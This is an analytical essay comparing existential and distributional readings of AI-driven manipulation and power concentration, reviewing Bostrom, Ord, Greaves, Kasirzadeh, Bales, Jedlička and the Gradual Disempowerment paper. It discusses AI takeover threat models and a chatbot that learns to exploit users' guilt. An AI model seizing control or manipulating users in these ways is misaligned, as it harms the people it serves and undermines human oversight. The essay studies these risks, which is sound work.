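# AI-driven manipulation and concentrated power: existential risk or gradual harm to most people?

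## What the disagreement is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write, converse and produce images at very low cost, and they do a growing share of the work firms used to pay people for. Many researchers expect this to make manipulation cheaper, because a government, a company or a fraudster can send each of a million people a different misleading message. They also expect it to concentrate economic, political or military power in a small group that no longer answers to others. Researchers disagree sharply about how bad this could get. Some think it could end humanity's prospects, while others expect it mainly to leave most people worse off without ending those prospects.

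*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) presents a careful version of the claim that the risk is existential. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. The argument has three steps. First, AI causes several distinct harms, including disinformation, cyberattacks, job losses and a greater concentration of wealth and power. Second, these harms interact and do far more damage together than they would separately. Third, the combined damage is large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

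The argument is strong because it assumes little about machines and doesn't depend on one conquering the world. Bales supposes that power stays spread among many governments and companies, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. He deliberately sets aside AI's benefits and argues only that the outcome is plausible enough to study, much as NASA studies how a space mission might fail. He leaves open how probable the outcome is.

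The rival claim is that AI will mainly do distributional harm, leaving most people with a smaller share of income, security or influence while a few gain. The strongest form of this claim requires no unprecedented event. On this view, wages fall where machines do the work, and the machines' owners collect the difference and spend part of it on influencing politics in their favor. Some people are ruined, but rival states and firms persist, rulers die, and a later generation can still tax, break up, vote out or overthrow whoever gained the most.

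Researchers have developed the two claims in separate literatures. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) notes that researchers usually put "existential" and "social" risks in different categories. She cites a 2023 CNN interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google to speak openly about existential risk. Hinton said his concerns were different from those of Timnit Gebru, who works on AI ethics, and that hers were not "existentially serious".

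### What counts as existential

Most later definitions of existential risk build on one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of that definition includes futures in which people survive. Bostrom's examples already included concentrated power and an extreme form of manipulation. In one, a fundamentalist movement comes to dominate the world, surveillance or mind-control technology makes its government impossible to overthrow, and human development stops permanently. In another, a small group controls the first superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and remakes the world according to its own values.

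Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorted the possibilities into four classes, and only the first involves extinction before technological maturity, meaning near-maximal control over nature:

- human extinction, before humanity reaches that maturity;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives and never reaches it;
- flawed realization, in which humanity reaches it in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed";
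- subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes permanently wrong.

"Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly fix the flaw afterwards. "Dismally" means that the world achieves only a small part of its potential value.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks more briefly, as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a permanent collapse of civilisation or lock-in to a failed world. Lock-in means that a state of affairs has become very hard or impossible to reverse. Ord describes the failed world as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". He excludes new dark ages, though they would be terrible, because humanity could recover from them.

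An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential by extinction, unrecoverable collapse or a permanent bad order. Everyday usage is narrower. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), finds that writers more often mean extinction alone. The journal review *Extinction of the human species* notes the wider category but treats existential and extinction risk as interchangeable for its own purposes. The narrower usage causes a lot of misunderstanding. Someone who calls AI-driven manipulation "not existential" may mean only that it will not kill everyone, which Bostrom and Ord could accept without changing their position.

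### Severity, reach and reversibility

How severely an outcome affects people, how many people it affects, and whether it can be reversed are separate questions, but Bostrom's schemes partly merge them. Bostrom's 2002 grid classifies risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). A terminal outcome annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so intensity partly depends on whether the harm can be reversed. The 2013 version extends scope to include all, or almost all, future generations, and defines "crushing" severity as death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life, so both axes now include permanence.

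That does no harm if the aim is to mark off the worst corner of the grid, but it makes manipulation and concentrated power harder to judge, because each question needs a different kind of evidence. Wage data can show how much people lose and how many lose it, but not whether a government forty years from now could restore it.

The table keeps reach fixed, so that every case covers the whole world, and separates the other two questions.

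| How bad life is for most people | Later generations can undo it | Nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Less income and less say, but decent lives | Owners of AI take most income for thirty years, until voters tax it back | A small owning class rules for good and keeps everyone else in comfort |
| Repression or misery | A Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, Bostrom's example | A world dictatorship that no revolt, rival or succession crisis ever ends |
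| Collapse of civilisation | Survivors rebuild industry after some centuries | Survivors never rebuild |

None of the outcomes in the middle column is an existential catastrophe, however dreadful. The lower two cases in the right-hand column are existential catastrophes on both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions. The comfortable oligarchy is harder to classify. It is permanent, but whether it is also "drastic" or "dismal" depends on how much of a good future's value lies in people governing themselves. That is a value judgement, which experiments and wage data will not settle, and Bostrom concedes in the 2013 paper that flawed realization calls for one.

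In the row for repression, daily life could be identical in both cases. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes such a case, called "Secret lock-in". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. In fact powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows it. Two observers in that world could agree about how people live and how monstrous the regime is, but disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe because only one of them expects it to fall.

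Greaves also gives the disagreement a mathematical form. She suggests that an existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future (the average over possible futures, weighted by probability). For an event C this comes to

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

where V is the value of the future, X is immediate and painless human extinction, and α is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves thinks 90% natural and 50% also reasonable. In the version she prefers, "if C" refers to what C would bring about, and so the mere discovery of a lock-in does not count as a second catastrophe.

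Whether a takeover qualifies as existential depends heavily on how likely it is to be permanent. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a permanent world dictatorship would destroy 95% of the future's value and a temporary one almost none. If the chance of permanence is p, the expected loss is about 0.95p of that value. The takeover then qualifies once p passes about 53% if α is 50%, or about 95% if α is 90%. At the 50% threshold, an analyst who puts p at 40% and another who puts it at 60% would disagree about whether the takeover qualifies, even if they describe the regime in the same words. The first analyst still has reason to worry, since a 40% chance of permanent tyranny is itself an enormous existential risk.

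Whether a harm counts as existential also affects its priority. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could hold at least 10^16 future human lives if a billion people can live on it sustainably for a billion years. If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. By that arithmetic, a harm that can later be repaired gets little priority. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this scheme demotes planetary violence to a lesser category and excludes genocide from the existential one by definition. Bostrom had partly answered this in 2002, when he wrote that an endurable risk is not necessarily acceptable and that a ten-year Reich would be terminal for many of the people it persecuted. This defends the definition better than the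 ranking, which still depends on giving possible future people full weight. A reader who gives them less weight will care more about distributional harm and less about whether it is classed as existential.

### Persuasion, manipulation and power

Persuasion changes what people believe or do by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation does so by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment. If a chatbot shows a voter accurate figures on a tax proposal and she changes her vote, that is persuasion. A language model manipulates when it helps a criminal write an email that claims to come from the victim's bank.

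Many cases fall between these. Bales points out that AI can infer things about a person's mental health from social media posts. A system might use this to pick, from ten true arguments, the one most likely to frighten an anxious reader. The message would be accurate but would persuade by exploiting the reader's anxiety. Kasirzadeh lists harm from "targeted or unwanted persuasion" under manipulation, which shows how easily persuasion and manipulation overlap.

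The difference between persuasion and manipulation affects how easily a change of mind can be reversed. Someone who changed her mind for a reason can change it back if she hears a better one, but someone who was deceived first has to discover the deception. Attitude scales measure how far opinions shifted, not how the shift came about, so evidence that AI persuades well is not yet evidence that it manipulates, let alone that the effect would last.

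Manipulation and concentrated power could also reinforce each other. People with money can buy advertising, media and computing power, and whoever controls a widely used AI system can influence what millions of people read. They can use that influence to protect their money and control, by weakening support for the taxes, competition cases or elections that would take them away. Each of these steps is an empirical claim and may not hold, for instance if rival owners push opinion in opposite directions. Where they do hold, the harm is especially hard to undo, because people have to recognise a harm before they organise against it, and manipulation can keep them from recognising it.

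Ord's "desired dystopias" are the extreme case. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* describes these as worlds in which a large part of the population favours what has happened, perhaps because people share a deeply flawed ideology. Such a world might have no spike in deaths, and possibly nobody living in it would call it a catastrophe.

### Whether there must be a decisive moment

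Unlike Bostrom's definitions, Ord's requires a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, and excludes any combination of events that is merely bad in sum. He writes that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh calls existential risk from one abrupt event, such as an AI takeover, "decisive". She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse permanently.

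Taken literally, Ord's wording rules out slow routes to existential catastrophe regardless of the evidence for them. Over fifty years, most people could lose their jobs, then their bargaining power, then reliable news, then courts that will hear them, and end up under an order nobody can change. That outcome is a locked-in failed world, which Ord's main definition covers. But the literal wording excludes it, because no single step was the catastrophe and the steps can't be counted together.

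Ord's treatment of climate change qualifies this. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* collects the relevant passages, in which Ord dates a slow disaster to its point of no return, even if the damage arrives much later, so the decisive moment need not be dramatic. On this reading, the fifty-year slide does include a catastrophe, which occurs when repair becomes impossible.

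There may be no such day, though. The chance of repair could fall from 90% to 5% over several decades without ever dropping by more than a point or two in a year. One of the definitions that Greaves considers doesn't require identifying a day. Under it, an existential catastrophe has occurred between two dates if the expected value of the future, calculated using objective chances, has fallen by a large enough fraction. Bostrom's 2002 scheme also included slow catastrophes called "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually but irrevocably loses the things people value.

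Ord expects AI to resemble nuclear weapons more than climate change, with sudden breakthroughs, abrupt catastrophes and few actors. He may be right, but this forecast about AI needs separate evidence, because a definition of catastrophe cannot support it.

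## Arguments that smaller harms add up to collapse

Most writers on AI risk have studied the abrupt kind of catastrophe that Ord expects. Kasirzadeh contrasts it with a slower route and sees no inherent reason to think the slower one less plausible. Her example of the abrupt route is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that Bostrom popularised, in which someone gives a superintelligent system the harmless-sounding goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips. This single system affects every part of the economy, and each resource it seizes makes it harder to stop.

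On the accumulative route to collapse, many AI systems cause harms that don't threaten civilisation individually. Some spread false news, some put clerks out of work, and some help criminals break into hospital computers. Kasirzadeh compares the way these harms build up to greenhouse gases, where no single emission matters much, and to nuclear stockpiles, which grow one warhead at a time.

The nuclear comparison also shows that a slow build-up can end abruptly, since a stockpile takes decades to assemble and a war could be over in a day. In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a similar scenario, in which AI systems accumulate power slowly and then destroy humanity all at once.

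### From a disturbance to a threshold

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of something affect one another, to trace the slow route to catastrophe through four stages. For example, an AI model that rates banks might receive corrupted data and overstate one bank's losses. This small disturbance, called the perturbation, starts the process. Trading programs at other firms then read the rating and sell the bank's shares, which spreads the error through a network.

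The next stage is the cascade, in which the effects grow as they spread. Among AI systems this can happen through an error cascade, where one system builds on another's mistake. For example, a lender's software might cut off the bank's credit because of the low rating. It can also happen through a feedback loop, where the disturbance returns to its starting point. The share price falls, and the rating model counts the fall as new evidence of trouble and lowers the rating again. Finally the bank reaches a threshold, where depositors withdraw money faster than it can sell assets, and it suddenly fails.

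Kasirzadeh applies this to whole societies by treating the economy, politics and the military as connected subsystems. Job losses can change who wins elections, and rivalry between states affects which AI research gets funded. In one political feedback loop, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

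Kasirzadeh's real-world examples of such chains come from automated trading and electricity grids. Markets reopened and engineers restored the power, partly because the society around them still worked. A civilisation has no such outside help, so the analogy may understate the danger. It also can't show how much damage a civilisation could take, and she doesn't estimate where the threshold lies or how close the world is to it.

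### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the stages with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants help people make decisions and keep them company, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over a network.

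Manipulation comes first. Deepfakes (convincing fabricated recordings) and other misinformation have made public information so unreliable that rational debate is nearly impossible. Each successful deception also makes the next one easier. For example, a woman who believes a fake video of a minister stealing relief money has a reason to distrust the minister's denial and the newspaper that prints it, so she has fewer trusted sources to check the next fake against. An AI assistant can also keep pressuring her for years and adjust to her responses, which a poster or television advertisement can't do. Asking friends privately offers little protection, because fabricated messages imitate them.

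Manipulation could contribute to collapse in this way only if its effects compounded over years, which is a much stronger claim than that AI can change someone's mind in one conversation. People who discover that a video fooled them may instead stop trusting videos. That would make them harder for a propagandist to persuade, but they might also ignore a true warning about a failing power grid. General suspicion could therefore weaken a society's response to a crisis without giving anyone control over what people think.

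In the scenario, AI destabilizes the economy. By 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. New jobs don't appear on the same scale because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Governments consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but corporations resist the taxes that would fund it. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

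The world economy has also split into two blocs with separate technology and financial systems, one led by the United States and the other centred on China. Smaller countries must join one or risk isolation. Automated sanctions and digital blockades are routine, and AI trading systems react to one another so fast that a disturbance in one market can destabilise others.

Kasirzadeh assumes these figures for the story rather than deriving them from an economic model. The failed basic income matters at least as much as the lost jobs. If a country lost 40% of its jobs but taxed the owners of the machines and paid everyone else well, it would have serious problems but could avoid mass poverty. The economic harm therefore depends on whether the people who gain from automation can block redistribution for a decade or more, which manipulation and surveillance could help them do.

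The remaining harms create the conditions for the final crisis. Criminals take over household devices and combine them into networks that attack power and communication systems. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Surveillance spreads through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves because someone might be watching.

The trigger is a coordinated, AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Blackouts spread, and already unstable financial markets collapse. Protests and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people ready to blame one another, which makes it harder to restore order. AI systems make more errors in the unfamiliar conditions, which disrupts hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

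The size of the trigger is a problem for the argument. The accumulative hypothesis is most distinctive when a modest shock brings down a weakened society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents' power supplies would be a disaster in any society. To show that accumulated harms, rather than the attack alone, caused the collapse, one would have to compare the scenario with the same attack on a world with trusted institutions and working safety nets. Such a world would probably cope better, which supports the idea that the earlier harms matter, but the scenario can't show how much.

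### Whether survivors could rebuild

Even the full sequence of blackouts, crashes and wars would be an existential catastrophe only if people never recovered from it. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing extinction or permanently ending development. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

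This answer is good on how far a collapse would spread but weaker on how long it would last. Many past collapses left functioning neighbours, whose traders and craftsmen could help with recovery, while a global one might leave none. But the tight connections that spread the damage from Covid-19 also spread vaccines, and the disruption did not become permanent.

By contrast, *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), classes mass unemployment, AI-enabled authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people and the failure of democracies under disinformation as "catastrophic", meaning that recovery is generally possible. It reserves "existential" for outcomes such as extinction or a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. A footnote describes irrecoverable collapse as possible but extremely improbable, but it relies on a single earlier analysis, which is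 weak support for such a strong claim. Still, Kasirzadeh offers no comparable argument that survivors would fail to rebuild.

Two later papers extend the accumulative idea without supplying that argument. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies it to jobs and suggests that declining shared prosperity and unequal access to AI could cascade into "catastrophic transitions". It draws a comparison with the industrial revolution, which was brutal for many workers but didn't destroy humanity's prospects. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea to daily conversations with AI, where harm may build up through repetition even though no single exchange breaks a rule. Its authors call their scenario illustrative and say it isn't evidence that every system develops this way.

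### Three claims about a polycrisis

Bales reaches a similar worry but relies less on a story. His argument is conditional on assumptions he doesn't defend, namely that AI grows more capable and widespread while power stays dispersed, people can keep up with change, and nothing resembles the paperclip maximizer. These assumptions still allow one country to be as dominant as the United States was after the Cold War, and they allow military drones and AI chief executives that act independently.

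Bales's first claim, HARMS, is that AI will do several distinct kinds of damage. His list includes disinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs, concentrated power, surveillance, new weapons and accidents. He counts kinds of harm rather than instances, since otherwise disinformation on two different days could count as two harms. The claim requires only several of these harms to occur, so it is the easiest of the three to accept. He concedes that some may not occur. For example, automation could raise productivity and create new work, although wages might still fall while workers retrain. He also thinks that disinformation campaigns had probably done little to change election results by early 2025.

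The second claim, INTERACTION, is that these harms make one another much worse. Bales argues that any harm that reduces society's capacity to respond to problems makes the other harms worse. He relies on this general mechanism rather than on links between particular pairs of harms (stolen files might help someone build a weapon, for example, and poverty might make people easier to deceive). He describes four ways the mechanism could work.

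Bales argues that inequality could undermine the social contract, drawing on historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality grows, more people seek elite positions, both to escape relative poverty and to gain power. Many fail, and some try to overthrow the elite with support from a resentful public. The result can be chronic unrest or attempted coups, which make it hard for the government to deal with anything else.

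Repeated emergencies could also exhaust a society. During the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, British health services had little capacity left for other needs. Frequent cyberattacks or outbreaks could have a similar effect, and people who have lived through several disasters may become defeatist.

Elites might fail to act because they feel less of the harm. A family that can pay for a private hospital is less affected when an accident closes the public one. This explanation fits unemployment and street violence better than a continental blackout or an engineered disease, which wealthy people would find much harder to avoid.

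Finally, disinformation and rapid change could leave people too ignorant or distrustful to agree on what is wrong. Bales's mechanism can work even if no propagandist persuades the public of anything in particular. A government can fail to respond to an outbreak just because half the population thinks it is made up.

The third claim, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm would cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales now lets go of his starting assumptions, which describe only where the process begins, and sets out three routes:

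- **Extreme power concentration.** A few people, companies or countries get most of the benefit from AI. Surveillance and autonomous armies protect them, and weakened institutions can't stop them from gaining more.
- **Systemic control loss.** Competition pushes companies and governments to hand decisions to AI. The systems serve narrow interests or chase measurable targets such as GDP (a country's total output), and any group that stops using them falls behind.
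- **AI takeover.** AI systems seize control of a society that has already given them a lot of power and is too disorganised to resist. They would need less ability and less ambition than they would to take over a healthy society.

Bales's routes all end with rulers or AI systems in charge, whereas order breaks down in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Bales better explains how the harm could become permanent, because a regime can actively prevent repair, while survivors of a collapse don't have to overthrow anyone before they rebuild. But his argument depends both on the harms accumulating and on the concentrated power lasting, and he says only that this power might persist for a long time if elites use it to keep control.

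His second and third claims are in some tension, as Bales notices, since a polycrisis first weakens governments and then produces unusually strong ones. AI could weaken some states and strengthen others, or a weak state could fall to a coup whose leaders then use AI to build a strong one. Both are possible, but each adds a step to the argument.

Bales says he has shown only that the outcome is plausible enough to study, not that it is more likely than not. His argument supports that, but it depends on three claims all being true, which is a reason for caution about concluding more. Bales gives no figures, but if a reader gave each claim a 60% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, the chance of all three would be about 22%, before allowing for the chance that the starting assumptions are wrong. That would still be alarming, but lower guesses at each step would shrink it quickly.

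### How feedback changes the total

Both arguments depend on harms causing further harms. In Bales's example, disinformation disrupts society and raises unemployment, unemployment alienates people, and alienated people believe more disinformation. He adds that such loops are especially worrying when the effect shrinks slowly with each round, or not at all.

A simple calculation shows why. It is purely illustrative, and neither Bales nor Kasirzadeh uses it. Suppose AI directly causes h units of harm, and each unit causes g further units in the next round. The total is

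h + gh + g²h + g³h + … = h/(1 − g), as long as g is below 1.

With h = 1, the total is 2 when g is 0.5 and 10 when g is 0.9. When g is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, so the total has no finite limit. Real harm would eventually stop growing, at the latest when nothing was left to damage.

People may respond by passing laws, going on strike, repairing systems or no longer using a product. If their response to each unit of harm prevents d units in the next round, the total harm becomes h/(1 − g + d), provided that g − d is below 1. Engineers call this damping, or negative feedback, because it counteracts the original change.

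| Further harm caused by each unit (g) | Further harm prevented by the response (d) | Total harm when h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0 | No finite limit |
| 1.1 | 0.4 | About 3.3 |

The formula makes sense of the claim that a society can weaken for years without much visible change. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the total only from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total. Because small changes in g can matter this much, estimating the accumulated harm requires a fairly precise value of g, which neither author gives. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations that might help.

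The total also doesn't measure whether the harm is permanent, since a terrible decade and a world that never recovers could both have a total of 20.

### The missing backlash

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that accounts of slow catastrophe, in the terms of this calculation, set d to zero. He criticises Kasirzadeh's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose influence as AI replaces them. Jedlička says that feedback in both accounts only reinforces the danger. In both, people watch their society slide towards disaster without mounting serious opposition, which he finds implausible because disruptive technology has so often provoked organised resistance.

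This objection is somewhat unfair to Kasirzadeh's general theory. Her sketch of the accumulative route zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she says that a society's capacity to correct itself declines as harms accumulate, which implies that it starts with some. In a footnote, she asks how to detect the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain the process. The objection is much fairer to the MISTER scenario, in which people respond to surveillance by censoring themselves, the riots after the blackouts deepen the crisis, and no protest, election or strike improves anything.

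Bales, whom Jedlička doesn't discuss, deliberately leaves damping out because he wants to study cases where things go badly wrong. He accepts that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and that a polycrisis might make people warier of a takeover. Jedlička's objection therefore does little to weaken Bales's claim of plausibility, but it is a strong reason not to read that claim as a forecast.

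Jedlička proposes several mechanisms that could redirect a slow slide. They don't all work in the same direction.

**Interpretation** comes first, because people act on what they think AI is doing, whatever its real effects. If workers blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused, they may still organise against AI. Jedlička's own example is a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. This is reinforcing feedback, so interpretation can speed up a crisis as easily as slow one.

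Mobilisation and countermobilisation are the closest thing to damping in Jedlička's account. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830–1834, which destroyed threshing machines. Recent examples include the 2023 Hollywood writers' campaign for rules on AI use. Skilled professionals who lose work to AI may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. But Jedlička also expects a rival bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and profits depend on AI and who would have the money and political power to defend it.

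**Path dependence and lock-in** mean that early choices constrain later ones. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a conflict between railways with different track widths and shaped the industry for a long time afterwards. Early rules for AI could likewise give people lasting protection, but early mistakes would be just as hard to undo.

**Differences between regimes** make a uniform worldwide decline less likely. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger job protection than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both deployment and public debate. If one region collapses, another might survive and help rebuild it. This is probably the best reason in Jedlička's paper to think permanent global collapse is less likely than Kasirzadeh's scenario suggests. These differences offer less protection against a cyberattack that crosses borders, and the rival blocs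 in her scenario are themselves a danger.

**Attachment and reactance** are opposite emotional responses to AI. Jedlička cites a controlled study in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. People who grow up attached to AI may defend it, which would weaken damping. Others may feel that AI threatens their freedom and push back, a response psychologists call reactance, and this would strengthen damping.

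Jedlička thinks these reactions could come before the most advanced AI does. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI provokes responses strong enough to change how people develop or govern it. A prediction of disaster could then prove false because people believed it and acted in time.

### Whether resistance would reduce the danger

Jedlička describes the outcomes of resistance as indeterminate and concedes that a suppressed revolt may strengthen the existing order, delay change for decades or settle a society's path permanently. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky, and he adds that a more capable AI could disrupt the processes that saved them.

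Conflict can also do harm of its own. In the illustrative calculation, a response with d = 0.4 reduces the total from 10 to 2 when g is 0.9. If the same response provokes violence or repression that adds 0.3 units of harm for each original unit, the total is 5, which is worse than 2 but better than no response. If the violence adds 0.5, it outweighs the damping and the total grows without limit. Whether backlash helps therefore depends on its form. A strike that wins a better contract reduces harm, but a civil war between AI's supporters and opponents could cause the collapse that the resistance was meant to prevent.

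Resistance may also come too late. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who builds on Kasirzadeh's distinction, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks reduced the cash they held in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so early failures caused little alarm and didn't lead to stricter rules. The system looked sound until its reserves fell below a tipping point. In the calculation, g rises for years while d stays close to zero.

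She doubts that cautious regulators would solve the problem. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Regulators who apply it to each new use of AI separately will usually allow that use, because it adds only a little risk and may bring real benefits. If they applied it to all uses together, they would probably be more cautious, but the principle doesn't specify which way to apply it. She suggests testing whole social systems, like the stress tests that central banks developed to see how banks would cope with sudden shocks.

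Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred have proposed that unrest over rapid automation could build support for a ban on making AI more capable. Cappelen and colleagues question how much such protest can achieve. They know of no good case in which labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automation, and say that unrest has mostly just delayed it. A partial exception is New Jersey, where a law inspired in part by worries about automation still bars drivers from pumping their own petrol. They add that discontented workers in one country have little influence on AI policy in another, and that AI becomes harder to remove as more of the economy depends on it.

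Their evidence is about bans, but damping the harm doesn't require one. A delay gives workers time to retrain. Unemployment insurance, a tax on the owners of AI or a union contract can keep automation from causing poverty while the machines keep running. So the Luddites' failure to stop the power loom doesn't show that resistance to AI would fail to reduce the harm.

Kasirzadeh does not seem to have replied to Jedlička in print. On the arguments so far, Jedlička's objection makes the MISTER scenario seem less likely to unfold as Kasirzadeh describes it, because people would probably fight back and countries would take different paths. The overall chance of an existential catastrophe falls by less, since some of those paths involve war or successful repression. Backlash should also protect people better against economic harm than against manipulation. People notice when they lose their jobs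 and can usually find others in the same position, so unemployment is likely to provoke an early response. Victims of manipulation often don't know about it, so it is harder to organise against.

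## Arguments that people lose influence without any disaster

People may have nothing to organise against if they lose influence slowly while life stays comfortable. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, describes such a decline, in which power stations keep running, shops stay full and no AI system seizes control. A firm replaces its accountants with cheaper software, a ministry lets an AI system draft its regulations, and a lonely man talks to a chatbot instead of his neighbour. Each decision makes sense to the person who makes it, but together these decisions could leave people permanently unable to steer the economy, culture or the state.

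### Why institutions serve people now

The argument starts from the observation that governments, markets and other large systems broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. People have some explicit control over these systems because they can vote a government out or refuse to buy a product. The systems also depend on people's work and consent. A factory owner needs workers who can read, and a general needs soldiers who will follow orders, so both have a reason to keep people healthy and reasonably content even when nobody votes on it. Kulveit and colleagues call the effect of this dependence implicit alignment, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

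AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes the dependence on people. Explicit controls such as voting then weaken too, even if their formal rules stay the same, because they partly rest on that dependence. A government that cancels an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and police who refuse to clear the streets. It would risk much less if machines did most of the work and the policing, and their owners paid most of the taxes.

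Some systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively. A games company earns more when players can't stop playing, and an AI system used to raise revenue might find ways to keep them playing that human designers never thought of. The argument doesn't require anyone to want power, because managers who keep people in their jobs on principle lose business to managers who replace them with AI.

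### Wages and property

People influence the economy mostly through the money they earn and spend. If AI takes over their jobs, they earn less, and firms have less reason to make what people want. Economists disagree about how far labour's share of income would fall. *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of a much larger economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford what they need. Growth could hide relative disempowerment for a long time because living standards would keep rising.

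The fullest published critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that lower wages don't by themselves move money from people to machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, more computing power can quickly supply more AI workers, and competition would push their pay down towards the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50% and give the money to people. The critic, who calls the notes very rough, accepts that most people would lose economic power, because few own much capital. But on this view, power becomes concentrated among people, some of whom remain in control.

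In the discussion beneath the notes, Kulveit argued in reply that it is difficult to buy a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it, and that both property and redistribution depend on a state that enforces them. Another participant, answering on his behalf, added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI adviser might be.

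The critic asked why the state would matter more than it does now, when property already depends on it completely. It would matter more because today's state also depends on the people who work and pay taxes, and AI would remove much of that dependence. A pension could then be less secure than it is now, even with the same legal basis.

People might also own things in name only. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from bodies that collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a lot of say over the taxes and could use the revenue, but the present King has almost no say. An AI-run investment fund could collect income for millions of people who had no real say in how it used their money.

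### Manipulation without a manipulator

People also influence one another through culture, including the stories they tell and the ideas they teach their children. As AI produces more of the news, entertainment and companionship that people consume, they have less say in which ideas spread. Harmful ideas can then spread without a propagandist, through a process that resembles natural selection.

Suppose a company tests several versions of a chatbot companion and keeps whichever one holds users longest. One version happens to tell a user that it felt hurt when he logged off. He feels guilty and comes back, so the company's software keeps that version and tries small variations on it. After many rounds the chatbot has become very good at exploiting guilt, although no engineer wrote the line and no manager asked for it. This is still manipulation, because it bypasses the user's judgment.

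Small advantages in keeping users add up quickly. In a made-up case, an honest AI companion keeps 90% of its users each month and a guilt-inducing one keeps 95%. After a year, the honest one has about 28% of its original users left and the other about 54%. A company that looks only at those figures will choose the manipulative version, and a company that refuses may lose the market to a manipulative competitor.

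*Gradual Disempowerment* adds a longer-term reason for concern. In the past, cultures that left their members unable to work tended to lose out to others, which kept the most destructive ideas in check. If machines do the work, a movement can ruin its followers' lives and still have plenty of money. Even the critic calls this a great point.

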